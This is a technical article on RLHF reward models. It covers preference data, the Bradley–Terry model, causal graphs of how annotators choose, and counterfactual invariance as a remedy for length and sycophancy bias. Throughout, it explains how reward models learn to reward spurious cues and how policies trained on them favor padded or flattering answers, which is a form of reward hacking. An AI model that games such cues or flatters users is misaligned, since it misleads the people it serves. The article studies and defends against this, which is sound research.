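# Counterfactual invariance and causal regularizers for reward models

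## Reward models, preference data and the vocabulary of causes

A reward model is a neural network that gives a numerical score to a language model's response to a prompt. Developers train it on human judgments about which of two responses is better, and then train the language model to write responses that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Reward models often learn to reward features that their designers do not want rewarded, such as the length of a response or its agreement with the user's opinion. A causal regularizer is an extra term in the reward model's training objective that penalizes this kind of dependence. The goal is counterfactual invariance, which roughly means that the reward would stay the same if the unwanted feature were different and everything not caused by that feature were unchanged.

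### From comparisons to a trained policy

Annotators usually find it easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, so the developer takes a prompt x, obtains two responses y₁ and y₂ from one or more language models, and asks a person to choose between them. The preference label L records the choice. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a public dataset of these preferences. A user asked who the president of South Africa was. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added advice about checking recent sources, and its answer won. The winning answer was accurate and also much longer, and the label doesn't show which of the two mattered.

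The usual statistical model of these choices is the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that each response has a hidden reward r(x, y) and that the probability of a choice depends only on the difference:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. To fit r, the developer takes a pretrained language model, replaces its output layer with one that produces a single number, and minimizes the log loss over the comparisons:

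loss = −average of log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)),

where y⁺ is the chosen response and y⁻ the rejected one. If the network ranks a pair correctly with a gap of 2, the pair costs 0.13; with the same gap in the wrong direction it costs 2.13. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, this is ordinary logistic regression on the differences between the two responses' features.

The next stage trains the language model, now called the policy π, to maximize

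average r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The KL term (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the policy has moved from a reference model π_ref, usually the model as it stood before this stage, and β sets the price of moving. The best policy has a closed form:

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / C(x),

where C(x) makes the probabilities for each prompt sum to one. The exponential matters a good deal for what follows, because it turns small differences in reward into large differences in behavior.

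### What comparisons leave open

Adding any function of the prompt, f(x), to the reward leaves the Bradley–Terry loss unchanged on every dataset, because f(x) appears in both rewards and cancels. It also leaves the best policy unchanged, because exp(f(x)/β) multiplies both the weight of every response and the normalizer C(x). *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) states these two results as lemmas. Comparisons therefore identify only differences in reward between responses to the same prompt, so a score of 3 on one prompt and −1 on another doesn't show which response is better.

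The scale of the reward is not arbitrary in this way, because doubling r changes the predicted choice probabilities. It also has the same effect on the policy as halving β.

This freedom doesn't affect the policy, but it can affect a penalty on the reward. Suppose f(x) adds 5 on every prompt that asks for an essay and nothing on prompts that ask for a date. Long responses now have higher rewards on average, although no comparison and no policy has changed. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, note this problem in their own regression measure of how much a reward relies on a feature, and give a centered version that avoids it.

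### Six causal terms and one example

In an imaginary dataset, every pair holds one accurate and one inaccurate answer of different lengths. Annotators choose the accurate answer nine times in ten, whatever its length. The accurate answer is the longer one in 70 of every 100 pairs. Longer answers therefore win 66 of every 100 comparisons, 63 because they are accurate and 3 because annotators make mistakes.

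A *causal graph* is a diagram with an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly affects. In the example, there is an arrow from accuracy to the label but none from length to the label.

An *intervention* sets a variable from outside and leaves the rest of the mechanism unchanged. For example, an editor intervenes on length by padding a short answer with restatements while keeping its facts the same. Selecting answers that are already long is not an intervention, because it doesn't change the length of any answer.

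A *potential outcome* is the value a variable would take under a given intervention. Each pair has two potential labels, one the annotator would give if the short answer were left as it is and one they would give if it were padded, and the data contain at most one of them. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) adapts this framework from medical-style treatment studies, with the prompt and its two responses as the treatment and the label as the outcome.

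A *confounder* is a common cause of two variables that makes them associated even if neither affects the other. If stronger language models write answers that are both longer and more accurate, model strength is a confounder of length and winning. The South African pair, in which GPT-4 wrote one answer and Flan-T5-XXL the other, looks like an example.

*Selection* occurs when whether a record enters the dataset depends on the variables under study. If visitors to a chat site vote mainly when one answer is both longer and more accurate, length and accuracy are correlated in the recorded pairs even if they are unrelated in the answers the models generate.

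An *environment* is a part of the data, such as one dataset, source or annotator pool, where the spurious association may differ from that in other parts. For example, the accurate answer might be the longer one in 70% of pairs on one site and 50% on another, while annotators on both sites choose the accurate answer 90% of the time.

Real preference datasets differ in how strongly length is associated with preference. The association is common but usually modest, and it is not universal. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) tested how well simple rules reproduce human choices. The rule of selecting the response that "is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" matched 52.2% of the choices it applied to in AlpacaEval, 57.1% in Chatbot Arena and 57.7% in PRISM. In the rankings collected for *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), preferred and rejected responses had no discernible difference in average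 length.

A spurious feature (Z) is one that the designer has decided should not affect the reward. For length, that decision is debatable, since a longer answer can be better because it covers more. *One Bias After Another* (2026) uses a narrower norm that is easier to defend: with correctness held fixed, verbosity alone should not lead a reward model to prefer an incorrect response.

### Why more data of the same kind does not help

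A shortage of training examples in which a short, accurate answer won may not explain why a reward model relies on length. With more comparisons, the model would not necessarily learn what annotators care about.

Sometimes it would. In the imaginary dataset, a network that could read accuracy perfectly would learn a reward gap of ln 9, or about 2.2, for accuracy and exactly zero for length. The trouble is that reward models cannot read accuracy perfectly, and length carries information about whatever they miss. Suppose the network's reading of which answer is accurate is right only part of the time, with errors unrelated to length. With unlimited data, the log loss then leads to these rewards for length:

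| How often the network reads accuracy correctly | Reward gap in favor of the longer answer | Factor by which the policy's odds of a long answer rise (β = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (pure guessing) | 0.66 | 28 |
| 75% | 0.59 | 19 |
| 95% | 0.27 | 4 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 |

The last column compares a long and a short answer to which the network assigns the same accuracy. Even a network that is right 95% of the time quadruples the probability of the long answer relative to that of the short one. These figures contain no sampling error, so more comparisons from the same source would only estimate 0.27 more precisely. The network has made no mistake by the standard of the log loss, because it has used cues that "genuinely predict the chosen response" (*Patterning in Practice*, 2026).

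Annotators' tastes are a second source of reliance. If people like long answers for their length, even a model that judges accuracy perfectly will learn to reward length, because length affects the label. There is some evidence of this in Anthropic-HH, a widely used preference dataset. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) describes a test in which people re-judged the 100 pairs whose labels the paper's method had flagged as most likely to reflect length bias. Without seeing the original labels, they disagreed with 47 of them, compared with 13 in a random sample of 100. The originally chosen answers in the flagged set often contained factual errors.

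Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, give the general theory. They study direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that fits the policy to the comparisons directly, with the reward implicit in the policy's probabilities. For policies that are log-linear in their features, and for small reward gaps, they derive the weight that a spurious feature receives with unlimited data. When accuracy and length each differ by +1 or −1 within a pair, as in the example, their formula makes the weight on length proportional to

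m_Z − c · m_A.

Here m_Z and m_A are the average amounts by which the chosen answer exceeds the rejected one in length and in accuracy, and c is the average product of the two differences. By their theorem, the weight is "generically" nonzero whenever chosen answers are longer on average or length varies with accuracy. The imaginary dataset is an exception, because m_Z = 0.32, c = 0.4 and m_A = 0.8 make the two terms cancel exactly. Length therefore enters the reward when it predicts the label beyond what the measured accuracy already predicts, not merely when it correlates with winning. Length has this extra predictive power when the network mismeasures accuracy or annotators favor length.

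Moya and colleagues split the error on new data into two parts. The estimation error vanishes as the number of comparisons grows, but where the weight is nonzero, the error due to the shift between training and deployment remains. They then trained a language model on synthetic choices between hotels. Price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better, while features such as lobby size and building age were only correlated with quality in the training data. The model chose correctly in 92% of test pairs that resembled the training data, in 74% when the researchers suppressed the correlation and in 64% when they reversed it. In a separate test with small neural networks, accuracy under the reversed correlation stayed near 25% as the sample grew. Both experiments were designed so that the spurious features were known, and natural preference data are messier.

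*WorldPM* (2025) trained preference models of up to 72 billion parameters on 15 million comparisons from public forums, and the models got steadily better at identifying deceptive features as data and model size grew. This result probably fits the table above, though it may seem to contradict it. More data and larger networks can improve how well a model judges accuracy, which moves it down the rows, but they don't change annotators' own taste for length. The same study found no scaling trend on measures of subjective preference.

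### Two families of remedy

One approach is to change the data. For instance, *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) adds pairs of equally good responses that differ in a spurious feature, and chooses the winner of each pair at random. Causal regularizers keep the comparisons unchanged and instead change the training objective, in one of two ways.

The first approach is to name the unwanted feature and penalize dependence on it. The objective becomes the Bradley–Terry loss plus λ times a penalty, where λ sets how much predictive fit the designer will give up for invariance. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, do this for length by sorting responses into length bins and penalizing differences between the bins' reward distributions. The designer must be able to measure the feature and must also choose the right kind of dependence to penalize.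 In the imaginary dataset, the ideal reward ignores length and gives 2.2 to an accurate answer and 0 to an inaccurate one. Long answers still average 1.5 and short answers 0.7, because more of the long ones are accurate. A penalty on every association between reward and length would therefore penalize the ideal reward. Whether such a penalty is appropriate depends on the causal graph, specifically on how length came to be associated with accuracy and with the label.

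The second way is to require stability across environments, without anyone having to name the feature. Take the two sites again, one where the accurate answer is longer in 70% of pairs and one where it is longer in 50%. A model that sees only length would learn a gap of 0.66 on the first site and zero on the second, while the gap for accuracy is 2.2 on both. If the training objective favors features for which the same predictor is best on every site, the model keeps accuracy and discards length. This works only because the sites differ. If the accurate answer were longer in 70% of pairs on both, the gap for length would be 0.66 on both, and requiring stability would not remove it.

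## Causal graphs of how a preference label arises

Length can predict preference for several reasons, and a length penalty that helps in one case can do harm in another. Several research groups have drawn causal graphs of how annotators choose. The graphs put length in different places, and one leaves out the annotator.

### Four published graphs

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar draw the process much as it happens. The prompt X affects two responses, Y and Y′. Each response, read together with the prompt, gives the annotator a hidden reward, and the two rewards determine the label:

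X → Y and Y′;  (X, Y) → R;  (X, Y′) → R′;  (R, R′) → L.

The graph has no arrow directly from a response to the label, so a response's length can affect the choice only by changing a reward. R is therefore the reward that explains annotators' choices, even if their reasons are undesirable.

They then add a variable C for the annotator's context, such as expertise or goals. An arrow from C to the rewards means that people with different contexts value the same response differently. If people write their own prompts, there is also an arrow from C to X, which makes C a confounder. For example, medical experts ask about niche topics, receive complex answers full of jargon, and like such answers more than other users do. Assigning prompts at random removes the arrow from C to X but not the one from C to the rewards.

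Wang and colleagues use four nodes: the spurious feature Z, the prompt-response pair T, the "true reward" R and the label L. Z affects the text, and the label depends on the true reward. A second arrow runs directly from Z to L and stands for biased labeling. They adapt this graph from one that Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues drew in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021) for text classifiers, and they take over its division of the text into three parts:

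- a part that Z does not affect;
- a part that Z affects and that in turn affects the label;
- a part that does not affect the label.

An invariant reward may use only the part that Z does not affect. (At one point Wang and colleagues attribute independence from Z to the part that does not affect the label. That part can vary with Z, and their argument needs the independence for the part that Z does not affect.)

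In the graph for text classifiers, Z affects the label only through the text, and a dashed line represents any other association between Z and the label, which comes from confounding or selection. In adapting this graph, Wang and colleagues replace the dashed line with a solid arrow, so in their version the bias is an effect of length on the annotator.

Their arrow from Z to T also needs interpretation, because the length of a finished answer is a property of the text and so can't cause it. The arrow makes sense if Z is something like a word target that the writer received beforehand. The graph contains only one response, although a label compares two.

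*RRM* (Liu, Xiong et al., 2024) sorts the influences on the label by whether they depend on the prompt. A contextual signal S depends on the prompt and both responses, and measures how much better one response answers the prompt than the other. An artifact A, such as length, bold type or a stock opening phrase, depends only on the responses. S affects the label, and the open question is whether A does too.

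They prove that preference data cannot always show which variables a label depends on. Suppose A and S are perfectly correlated, so that A = bS + a, and the label depends only on S, with weight w. A model in which the label depends on A with weight 1 and on S with weight w − b, with a suitable constant, gives the same choice probabilities, so no amount of preference data can distinguish the two.

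To solve this, they add training pairs and set the labels by rule. A response written for the prompt beats a response written for some other prompt, and two responses written for other prompts tie. They claim that training on these pairs removes the arrow from A to L. Lamparth and colleagues point out that this guarantee depends on the assumed graph, the labeling rule and faithfulness, the assumption that the data contain no independences beyond those the graph implies.

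I would add a problem with the sorting itself.

Clear grammar counts as an artifact because it depends on the response alone, while agreement with an opinion stated in the prompt counts as a contextual signal because it depends on the prompt. Most designers would want to treat grammar as a signal and agreement as an artifact.

In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) use a graph that starts from the prompt's intention W. The intention and an artifact Z produce the response. The graph ends with the reward model's score and includes no human label. They assume that Z is independent of the prompt and its intention, and that the response's embedding (its representation as a list of numbers) is a sum, f(W) + g(Z). Under these assumptions, artifacts tend to cancel across many responses to one prompt, while the intention remains.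 They therefore train a decoder to reconstruct the prompt from a response, and use the reconstruction error as an extra signal in reward training.

Lu and colleagues conclude that this removes Z "as a confounder". But a confounder of intention and reward would have to affect both, and their graph rules out any link between Z and W. The independence assumption is also doubtful for length, since a prompt that asks for an essay gets a longer answer than one that asks for a date. In their tests, the decoder ranked an original answer above a stylistic rewrite of it 87.7% of the time, but it ranked the human-chosen answer above the rejected one only about half the time. They interpret the second result as a sign that their signal complements human preferences. It also weakens their causal argument, which depends on chosen answers matching the prompt's intention better than rejected ones on average.

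### Four reasons why longer answers win

A text's length may reflect its content. Veitch and colleagues give the example of an enthusiastic reviewer writing a longer, more detailed review, which readers find more helpful. Similarly, a complete answer to a hard question usually requires some elaboration.

Annotators may also like length itself. *BA-DPO* (2026) models this kind of preference by giving each annotator a personal coefficient b. The annotator chooses as if the reward were r(x, y) + b · Z, where Z is an attribute that the user of the method has declared to be a bias. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) describes an experiment in which longer explanations from a language model made people more confident in its answers without helping them tell correct answers from incorrect ones. This is some evidence that length sways people, but the experiment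 measured confidence, and preference may behave differently.

A common cause, such as model strength, may affect both an answer's length and whether it wins. Annotator context, such as expertise, works differently. Both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, so the annotator's expertise cannot by itself explain why one is longer, but it can make detail count for more on the prompts that experts write. A reward model may then attribute the experts' preference for detail to the niche topics they ask about.

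Finally, the way comparisons are selected for the dataset may link length and preference. Suppose annotators choose the longer answer half the time, and a developer keeps only the comparisons where an AI judge agrees with the annotator. If the judge picks the longer answer 70% of the time, regardless of what the annotator chose, then the longer answer wins 70% of the remaining comparisons, even though neither the annotators nor the answers have changed.

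### What randomization would reveal

In all four cases, longer answers win more often in ordinary preference data, so these data can't tell the cases apart. Experiments could, depending on what the experimenter randomizes. The experimenter could pad a randomly chosen copy of an answer while keeping its content fixed, give the writer a random word target and let the content change with it, or leave the answers alone and assign pairs to annotators at random. The last design is close to what Kobalczyk and van der Schaar call the gold standard.

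| Why longer answers win | Random padding, content fixed | Random word target | Unaltered pairs, random annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length carries content | Association disappears | Association remains | Association remains |
| Annotators like length | Remains | Remains | Remains |
| Stronger models write longer and better answers | Disappears | Disappears | Remains |
| Selection into the dataset | Disappears if every judgment is kept | Disappears if every judgment is kept | Disappears if pairs are unfiltered and every judgment is kept |

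Only random padding isolates annotators' preference for length. Randomly assigning annotators removes the confounding from medical experts, but not from model strength, which still affects both the length and the accuracy of an answer.

In practice, it is hard to pad an answer without changing anything else. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, use a language model to rewrite answers, and note that it also fixes typos and changes formatting. They therefore rewrite twice. To measure the effect of length, for instance, they would lengthen a short answer, shorten the result, and compare the two rewrites, so that changes common to both cancel. This works if the side effects don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and if their effect on the reward simply adds to that of the attribute being studied. The first condition seems doubtful for length, because lengthening an answer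 tends to add detail and shortening it tends to remove some.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used this procedure to make answers longer, more structured, heavier in jargon, more sycophantic or vaguer. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. The preference models in the study chose the longer answer 60.1% of the time. On average across the five features, a feature's presence correlated at −0.12 with human choices and +0.36 with a reward model's choices. People in this experiment therefore did not generally prefer the features that the reward model favored.

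This is probably the nearest thing to a padding experiment on human preferences, but its padding added information as well as length. In one published example, a short sentence on the benefits of exercise became a long one that also mentioned jogging, 30 minutes a day and the hormone cortisol. If annotators had preferred the long version, they might have been rewarding the extra information.

*Judging the Judges* (2026) handles this better, though it uses AI judges instead of people. It pairs 50 answers with versions expanded mostly with filler, and 25 complete answers with versions cut to about 40% of their length. A judge that chooses by length alone and one that chooses by quality should both prefer the complete answer to the cut one, but only the first should prefer the expanded version. Three of the judges tended to prefer the expanded versions and also chose the complete answer in 88%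 to 100% of the other pairs, which suggests that they responded to both length and content.

### When observed choices identify causal effects

Most developers have only the choices that annotators happened to make. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar state when such data are enough. Let L(x; y, y′) be the potential label that a person would give if shown prompt x with responses y and y′. They need three premises:

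- *Consistency*: the recorded label is the person's potential label for the prompt and responses they actually saw.
- *Unconfoundedness*: people's potential labels are independent of which prompt and responses they see. This fails when experts write their own prompts.
- *Positivity*, a form of overlap: every combination of a prompt and two responses has a probability strictly between 0 and 1.

Their Proposition 1 then says that the average potential label equals the average observed label:

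E[L(x; y, y′)] = E[L | X = x, Y = y, Y′ = y′].

In the proof, unconfoundedness means that the people who saw this combination are no different on average from everyone else, and positivity guarantees that such people exist. Consistency means that the labels they gave are their potential labels. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the difference in reward then follows from the log odds. If annotators differ in a known context C, these assumptions must hold within each type of annotator.

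Positivity is unrealistic for whole texts because almost no pair of responses appears twice. Proposition 2 therefore gives the same result with features in place of texts, under two assumptions. *Latent sufficiency* means that a limited set of features of the prompt and response captures everything that affects the reward. *Latent positivity* means that every combination of those features occurs. A developer can then predict the choice for a new pair from old pairs with the same features.

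The model has to include the prompt's features even though both responses share them. The ideal level of conciseness may be higher for a summary than for a story, and if so, the prompt's effect doesn't cancel when one reward is subtracted from the other.

These assumptions are much weaker than positivity for whole texts, but still demanding. If complete answers are almost never short, few examples can separate the effect of completeness from that of length, and if the two are perfectly correlated, none can. Liu and colleagues found the same obstacle in their graph. The developer must also know the features or learn them from data, and leaving out one that affects the reward can bias the estimated effects of the others.

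If the features are known, the same premises identify the effect of each one. The authors measure a feature's effect as the probability that a response with the feature beats a response without it when all other features are equal. They average this probability over the other features, using a distribution that the analyst chooses. A value of 50% means no effect.

### A real effect that the designer does not want

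In a new version of the imaginary dataset of accurate and inaccurate answers, annotators do like length. They choose as if accuracy added 2.2 to an answer's score and being the longer answer added 0.5. This version assumes that all the premises hold, the data are unlimited and the network detects accuracy perfectly.

The analysis then correctly estimates that length is worth 0.5. Between two equally accurate answers, the longer one wins 62% of the time, as it would in a perfect padding experiment. With β = 0.2, a policy trained on this reward would raise the odds of a long answer over an equally accurate short one by a factor of 12. Length has a real causal effect on the label, so estimating causal effects correctly doesn't remove that effect from the reward.

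A designer who wants length to be worth zero wants a reward g that differs from h, the reward that explains the labels. Under the premises above, the data identify differences in h. They don't identify g, because the designer decides whether the taste for length is a spurious bias or a legitimate preference, and the same labels are compatible with either decision.

The literature uses "causal" both for reward models that capture what influences users' preferences and for those that exclude unwanted influences, so the difference is easy to miss. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar want a model of what influences users' preferences, so if users like length, their model must include it. Wang and colleagues want to remove the effect of length from the reward. They describe their method as learning "true" causality, but a footnote explains that true here "represents the user's belief about what is true".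 Their graph has a causal arrow from Z to the label L. When the problem comes from that arrow, their penalty is meant to keep a real cause of the label out of the reward.

Other papers build the decision into their definitions. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the ground-truth reward depends only on the prompt and on "causal attributes" such as factuality, and uses a language model to list those attributes. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) classes length among the factors that do not influence the true reward. It also describes spurious features as "not causally related to human labels", which is a different claim and is false wherever annotators prefer longer responses.

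Veitch and colleagues are more candid. They call the question of which dependencies are spurious "a problem-specific judgement" for the analyst.

Srivastava and colleagues assume that the relationship between causal attributes and reward stays the same when the annotators or the answer-writing models change, while spurious correlations may change. This suggests a more objective test for spurious attributes, which is to check whether their correlation with reward is stable across datasets. Stability is useful evidence about confounding and selection, which often vary between datasets, but it does not settle which attributes are spurious, because a taste for length that all annotators share would also be stable.

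Even when spuriousness is defined by the causal graph, it depends on which features the designer lists. Lamparth and colleagues call a feature causally spurious if it affects the true reward only through other features on that list. Suppose length matters only because longer answers are more comprehensive. Length is then spurious if comprehensiveness is on the list, but if comprehensiveness is left out, length has a direct arrow to the reward and counts as relevant.

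Evidence can inform this decision. If longer explanations make people more confident but no better at spotting errors, that is a good reason to discount the effect of length on their choices, at least where accuracy is the goal. However, Lamparth and colleagues note that length can contribute to the true reward through comprehensiveness, in which case a correction that sets its contribution to zero can make the policy worse by the designer's own standard.

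## What it means for a reward to be counterfactually invariant

A designer who decides that length should not affect the reward must still specify which kind of change in length should leave the reward unchanged. Padding an answer with restatements and asking its writer for a longer answer both increase length, but a reward can be invariant to the first change and not to the second.

### The definition

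Veitch and colleagues state the definition for a predictor f that takes a text X as input. Let X(z) be the text that would have existed if the spurious feature Z had been set to z and all else had stayed fixed. The predictor is counterfactually invariant to Z if

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′,

apart from cases with probability zero. Wang and colleagues carry this over to rewards by replacing the text with the prompt-response pair T:

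r(T(z)) = r(T(z′)) for all z and z′.

The equation applies to each text separately, not to averages over texts. It is a condition on the reward model alone, so it can hold even if annotators care about Z. "All else" covers only what Z does not cause, so if changing Z causes other changes, those are part of T(z′).

Suppose someone asks why their bread didn't rise, and Z is the word target that the writer of the answer receives. With a target of 100 words, the writer's answer, T(100), would name two causes, old yeast and a cold kitchen. With a target of 50 words, the same writer's answer, T(50), would name only the yeast. A reward of one point per correct cause gives 2 to T(100) and 1 to T(50), so it is not invariant to the word target. A reward of one point for naming the yeast, and nothing for anything else, is invariant because it gives 1 to both answers.

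### What an invariant reward can depend on

In this example, the yeast belongs to the part of the text that Z does not affect. Veitch and colleagues prove that, at least when Z is discrete, such a part always exists and a predictor is invariant if and only if it depends only on that part.

The proof uses a list of every version of the text that could have existed, here T(50) and T(100). Changing Z changes which version appears but not the list, so it cannot change a reward that depends only on the list. Conversely, an invariant reward gives every version on the list the same score, so the list alone determines the score. The unaffected part of the text is whatever can be worked out from the version that appeared and also from the list alone. This includes naming the yeast but not naming the cold kitchen, which depends on which version appeared.

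Veitch and colleagues show that, because of this restriction, the best invariant predictor does not use content that Z affects, even if that content would be useful everywhere the model is used. In the bread example, it disregards the cold kitchen, no matter how often cold kitchens are to blame.

*Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) proves that in almost all causal models with discrete variables, a function that is counterfactually invariant to Z can use only variables that Z does not affect, directly or indirectly. If Z affects every variable, the function has to be constant and so carries no information. Exceptions need a special structure. In one of the paper's examples, Z adds either 0 or 2 to a number, so a function that depends only on whether the number is odd or even is invariant.

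If a tighter word target makes a writer even slightly more likely to drop any given fact, then Z, here length, affects every fact, and by this result a strictly invariant reward would probably have to give all answers the same score. Padding is more like the odd-and-even exception, because it changes the text but leaves the facts readable.

### Conditions that are easy to confuse with invariance

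A reward can be counterfactually invariant to length without having the same average for long and short answers, and equal averages don't guarantee invariance. In the imaginary dataset of accurate and inaccurate answers, long answers are better on average, so the ideal reward is higher on average for them, but padding an answer would not change its reward.

A reward model can give long and short answers the same average reward without being counterfactually invariant to length. Suppose it gives 1 to long answers and 0 to short ones on technical questions, and does the reverse on casual questions. If the two kinds of question are equally common and half the answers to each are long, then long and short answers both average 0.5, but switching any answer between long and short changes its reward. The average causal effect of length, which Reber and colleagues estimate with their double rewrites,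 is also zero, because +1 on technical questions cancels −1 on casual ones. An estimate of zero therefore doesn't establish invariance. Fawkes and Evans use a similar example with two coin flips, in which the outcomes have the same distribution for both values of Z although changing Z flips every individual outcome.

Equal accuracy does not guarantee counterfactual invariance. Suppose a reward gives 2.2 for accuracy and 0.5 for being the longer answer. In the imaginary dataset it always ranks the accurate answer first, because 0.5 never outweighs 2.2, so it matches annotators' choices 90% of the time whether the accurate answer is longer or shorter. A policy trained on it would still favor the longer of two equally accurate answers. Conversely, if annotators make more mistakes when the accurate answer is shorter, an invariant reward will match their choices less often on those pairs.

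The hotel experiments in *Selective Tie Learning* show that a reward model can become more accurate without becoming more invariant. Moya and colleagues measured violations of invariance directly, as the mean squared difference in reward between two profiles of a hotel that differed only in irrelevant fields such as lobby size. They then continued training an existing model with 2,000 such pairs added as ties. On test pairs where the irrelevant fields carried no information, accuracy rose from 73% to 87%, but the mean squared difference also rose, from 27 to 33. Part of that increase may reflect a larger overall reward scale, since doubling every reward quadruples this measure.

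A third condition concerns differences in reward between responses to the same prompt. Comparisons identify nothing else, so it may seem enough to require that these differences be invariant. Whether it is enough depends on what changes:

- If Z changes one response and leaves the other alone, the condition is equivalent to the definition for that response. The difference r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) stays the same exactly when r(x, y₁) does.
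- If Z changes both responses together, the condition is too weak. A reward with a fixed bonus per word passes when an editor pads both answers by 50 words, because the bonuses cancel.
- If Z belongs to the prompt, the condition is weaker than the definition, but harmlessly so. A bonus for every response whenever the user sounds confident violates the definition, but it depends only on the prompt and so doesn't affect the policy.

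### Hard cases

Suppose a reward gives one point per correct cause, and consider the 50-word answer that names only the yeast. If the content stays fixed, its 100-word counterpart names the yeast and repeats itself, so both answers score 1, as most designers would want. If only the prompt and the writer stay fixed, the 100-word counterpart also names the cold kitchen, so it scores 2, and most designers would want that higher score. The same reward is therefore invariant to padding but not to the word target, which seems right in both cases.

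Reber and colleagues hold content fixed, since their two versions are "identical in all aspects except for the attribute". They add that some ambiguity is unavoidable because the wording of a rewriting instruction partly determines which attribute changes.

Two other papers suggest that invariance to the word target would remove something valuable. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues studied language models that judge pairs of responses. They split a response's win rate into desirability and information mass. Desirability covers qualities such as correctness and does not depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the response, which does depend on length. In their experiments, length affected the judgments through information mass. In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, Bu, Huo and colleagues argue that earlier corrections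 for length made reward models less accurate by neglecting length's legitimate influence on preferences.

A finer definition could allow the word target to affect the reward through the facts an answer includes, but not through filler. *Learning Counterfactually Invariant Predictors* (Quinzan, Casolo and colleagues, 2024) describes path-specific definitions of this kind but doesn't adopt them. Such a definition requires choosing which paths to allow, and the quantities it defines are even harder to estimate from data.

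If a user asks for at most 50 words, padding a 40-word answer to 100 words makes it worse, even though the prompt and the facts stay fixed. The reward should therefore not be invariant to all changes in length. A designer could require invariance only among lengths within the limit, or could redefine Z as the number of words over the limit and not require invariance to it. *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling* proposes a reward model that separates people's preferences about meaning from the length that a prompt requires.

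Wang and colleagues built a dataset to study sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In each prompt, the user guesses the correct answer but expresses doubt. The researchers put "Yes, you are right." at the start of the chosen response in 80% of pairs and at the start of the rejected response in the other 20%. They measured sycophancy by how consistently the trained policy used the phrase. Because the phrase is true for every prompt, the experiment tests whether a method can remove a habitual phrase, not whether it stops a model from endorsing errors.

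At least three different changes could count as a change in agreement:

| What changes | What stays fixed | Is invariance wanted? |
|---|---|---|
| The user's guess | The question, and a response that doesn't mention the guess | Yes |
| The phrase "Yes, you are right." | The question, the guess and the rest of the response | Perhaps, if the guess is correct; no, if it is wrong |
| Whether the response endorses the guess | The question and the guess | No, because correctness changes too |

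The first change is the best test of sycophancy. It alters the prompt, so the differences in reward between responses are what need to stay the same.

Veitch and colleagues ran one experiment on sentence pairs in which the second sentence contradicts the first, follows from it, or does neither. Second sentences with words such as "not" are much more likely to be contradictions. The researchers set Z by checking whether the text contained a negation word, but they interpreted it as a proxy for whether the writer intended to use negation.

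The two interpretations require different behavior from a predictor. Suppose the first sentence is "The man is asleep" and the second is "The man is not awake." Deleting "not" while keeping the other words fixed turns agreement into contradiction, so the predictor should not be invariant to the deletion. If the intended relation stays fixed and only the intention to use negation changes, the author might write "The man is sleeping" as the second sentence instead, and the predictor should be invariant to that change.

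Using word count as a proxy for a writer's word target or habit of padding raises the same problem. Writers with the same target can produce different counts, and a writer can reach a given count with facts or with filler.

### Enforcing the definition with edited pairs

If an editor can produce both T(z) and T(z′), a developer can enforce the definition directly by training the reward model to score the two versions as a tie. The tie loss is −½[log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)], where Δ is the difference between their rewards, and it is smallest at Δ = 0. Srivastava and colleagues' method, Crome, combines ties with pairs in which a language model has improved or worsened one causal attribute, so that the reward stays sensitive to quality. They tried several kinds of tie. In one, a language model rewrites the rejected answer to match the chosen answer's content while keeping the rejected answer's style,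 which is close to what the definition requires. In another, two existing answers are placed under an unrelated question. This needs no stylistic editing, but the answers can differ in content as well as style. The unrelated-question ties did best on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. The content-matched ties did best on reWordBench, which alters the test's inputs without changing their meaning and so is closer to a test of invariance. Moya and colleagues use edits that a program can make exactly, such as deleting inserted emojis or swapping the irrelevant fields of a hotel profile. One of their methods picks the ties on which the current model's rewards differ most. When they trained a fresh hotel model with 500 of these ties, the mean squared difference in reward was 1.4, compared with 5.1 for 500 random ties and 27 for no ties. All these methods depend on edits that preserve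 quality, and errors in the rewritten pairs can teach the model to ignore real differences.

Length is much harder to edit than emojis. Wang and colleagues say that it is very hard to create a 50-word counterfactual of a 100-word response, and they penalize an independence signature instead. Kim, Oh and Lee (2025), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, explain why: length and content vary together in natural responses, so changing one usually shifts the other. They nevertheless generate responses with the same meaning and different lengths, and others with different content and similar lengths. Their approach rests on three assumptions:

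- A response splits approximately into content and length.
- An editor can change one and preserve the other.
- When two responses are about equally long, any difference in preference reflects the quality of their content.

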